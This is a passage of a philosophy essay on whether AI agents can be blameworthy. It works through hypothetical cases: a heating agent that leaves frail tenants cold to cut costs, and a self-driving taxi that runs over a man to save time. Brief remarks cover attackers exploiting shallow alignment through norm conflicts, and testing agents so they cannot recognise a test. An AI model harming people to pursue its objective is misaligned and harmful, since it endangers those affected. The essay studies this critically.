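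People also change by learning. A landlord might treat his tenants better after an argument with his sister, and we would not conclude that he had been incapable of it before. But he revised his own aims after hearing her reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think responsibility requires an agent to be able to criticise or revise its aims in this way. When developers retrain the heating agent, they revise its aims for it, and the examples they use need not give it any reason to change. If it read the tenants' complaints, changed its plan because of them and kept to the change, it would show an ability of its own.

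Retraining can still reveal a capacity the model already had. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their harmful models on correct trivia answers, much of the damage seemed to disappear. Those answers cannot teach a model why a tenant's health matters, so if concern for people comes back after such training, the harmful model must have kept most of what that concern requires. This resembles the "dormant capacity" for empathy that Shoemaker allows a hardened mafioso. For Fischer and Ravizza, though, this capacity would count only if new facts could have restored the concern without any retraining.

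The idealised psychopath has no such ability in reserve, and treatment may not give real psychopaths the ability they are said to lack. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks intensive behavioural programmes show promise for reducing the harm psychopaths do, but not for curing them. The heating agent's incapacity, by contrast, might last only until its next update. This difference matters when deciding what to do with the agent and the landlord, but not when deciding whether they had an excuse at the time. A cure for psychopathy discovered tomorrow would not make the landlord any more to blame for last winter. If retraining is cheap, that counts mainly against the developers, who could have corrected the agent and have less excuse if they knew about the problem and did nothing.

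### Blame for lacking a desire

An AI may be open to a milder kind of blame even if it could not have responded to moral reasons. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some current or near-future AI systems are blameworthy in the attributability sense. This kind of blame is disapproval without resentment, and it does not imply that the system deserves punishment.

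Altehenger and colleagues' main example is a pair of taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane, works out that stopping would delay him and that nobody would find out, and runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that makes the same calculation and does the same thing. It seems fitting to call Travis ruthless, and they argue that we should say the same of Tesber.

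The argument relies on a principle from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that an agent is blameworthy for an act if an intrinsic desire for something bad explains it, or if the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good does. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, and it would have stopped if it had had a strong enough one.

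This assumes that a taxi can have desires. On a common view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it calculates will raise profits. Arpaly and Schroeder explain desire in terms of how a creature learns. On their account, a man intrinsically wants his dance partner to smile if her smile triggers a signal in his brain that reinforces the steps he has just taken. Reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them, works in much the same way. Only theories that identify desires with dispositions to feel something leave real doubt about whether Tesber has desires, and Altehenger and colleagues think nobody can yet rule out feelings in such a system.

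Arpaly and Schroeder's learning theory fits the heating agent less well than it fits Tesber, which is still learning from its profits in the example. If the heating agent stopped learning when the developers installed it, falling costs no longer reinforce its behavior, so on this theory it may have no intrinsic desire for low costs. The view that desires are dispositions to act avoids this problem.

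A missing desire also has to explain the act, which it can do only if the agent could easily have had the desire. We can say that crops failed because the rains did not come, since the rains could easily have come. We would not say that they failed because aliens did not grant eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would have saved them. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have wanted to avoid killing people, because its designers could have given it that desire. Biology prevents a dog or a toddler from having such a sophisticated desire, so neither is blameworthy for lacking it.

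But Tesber could not have done what its designers could have done. Two taxis might run over the man after the same calculation, yet only one would be blameworthy if the other's manufacturer had used a design that was very hard to change. That seems wrong, because both taxis are equally ruthless. The argument may also excuse the idealised psychopath, if his biology rules out concern for others as firmly as a dog's does. Altehenger and colleagues would not welcome this, since they cite several philosophers who think psychopaths are blameworthy in the attributability sense. They could reply that the psychopath might easily have had a better childhood, but this would not apply to a psychopath whose condition was wholly genetic.

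The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots are like victims of manipulation because engineers give them their goals. The heating agent did get its goal from training, but Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless act is ruthless whatever made the agent that way.

If Altehenger and colleagues are right, all four versions of the heating agent are blameworthy in this limited sense, because each lacks a strong enough desire for the tenants to be well. Tesber needs no moral beliefs to be ruthless, so it doesn't matter whether the heating agent is a forecaster or a believer. This view supports the tenant's daughter in calling the agent callous, but not in resenting it. Attributionists such as Talbert would consider her resentment justified too. Altehenger and colleagues do not go that far, because they think combining attributionism with a desire-based theory has implausible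 results.

### Conforming to a norm and being committed to it

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, sets a much higher standard by requiring an accountable AI to be committed to the norms it breaks. Developers mostly train models to conform to norms, but conformity is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Anyone accountable for breaking a norm has failed to conform to it, so conformity cannot be necessary. It is not sufficient because a system can conform for reasons that have nothing to do with the norm. Fleig-Goldstein cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces only "shallow alignment", in which a model learns to refuse certain requests but not to reason about conflicts between norms. An attacker can then exploit a conflict between honesty and avoiding harm.

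An agent committed to a norm must be ready to criticise itself or accept criticism from others when it falls short, and to try to do better. If it breaks the norm, it is at least a candidate for blame, whereas an agent that breaks a norm without being committed to it is, in Fleig-Goldstein's terms, an "incompetent system". The heating agent could make accurate moral statements and still be an incompetent system, because even an agent that believed such statements could admit that its act was wrong and have no intention of doing better.

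This standard seems too high. An ordinary landlord might have no commitment to his tenants' welfare, although he could easily have formed one. He would then count as incompetent, but most of us would consider him clearly blameworthy. Requiring only the *ability* to form such a commitment would be more plausible, but that is close to the capacity condition.

Fleig-Goldstein also proposes detecting an AI's commitments by testing whether it keeps pursuing an aim as well as it can when its own resources change. For example, one could halve the heating agent's computing power. If the agent were committed to the tenants' safety, it should give up detailed forecasts of gas prices before it stopped checking on the frailest tenants. This test does not require reading the AI's internal states. Fleig-Goldstein expects that to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, citing evidence that attempts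 to identify what a model believes can fail when researchers add a "not" to a sentence.

This would be a useful test of the agent's priorities, because it does not rely on what the agent says. But the heating agent would probably pass it for its commitment to low costs. The test therefore seems to detect any aim that a system pursues resourcefully, whether or not the system thinks it *ought* to pursue it. To distinguish an agent's commitment to a moral norm from a goal that it merely pursues persistently, the test would also have to check something else, such as how the agent responds to criticism.

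### Why capacity does more work than knowledge

For Shoemaker, Watson and Nelkin, the heating agent's accountability depends on whether it is movable, and their verdicts would probably be the same if it were a believer rather than a forecaster. Levy is the only one for whom knowledge matters most, and neither condition matters much for Talbert. But several of these verdicts are inferences, and the number of philosophers who hold a view is a poor guide to whether it is right.

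A better reason for giving capacity more weight is that the epistemic condition already depends on it, because that condition also covers agents that could be expected to know. The two forecasters are equally ignorant of what is wrong with their plans, but only the movable one could have found out by treating the tenants' illness as something that might matter. Its ignorance is like that of the doctor who skipped the chart. Whether ignorance excuses either forecaster therefore depends on what it was able to do. Capacity does not depend on knowledge in the same way, since an immovable believer knows that the act is wrong but is no more able to refrain than the immovable forecaster.

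Levy and Talbert could object that an unused ability does not change the attitude an act expresses. That seems right, and anyone who thinks blame is only a response to that attitude should care more about what the agent knew, and how it regarded what it knew, than about abilities it didn't use. But when we resent or sanction an agent, we also make demands of it, and it is hard to see how those demands can be fair if the agent could never have met them.

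Capacity is also easier to investigate in an AI. Asking more questions may never distinguish a good enough forecaster from a believer, because both give the same answers, but movable and immovable agents act differently when the facts change. The developers could copy the heating agent and give the copies thousands of different tenants, winters and gas prices, taking care that none of them could recognise a test. If no copy ever left the heat on for a tenant's sake, that would not prove the agent incapable of it, but it would be much better evidence than anyone is likely to have about the landlord.
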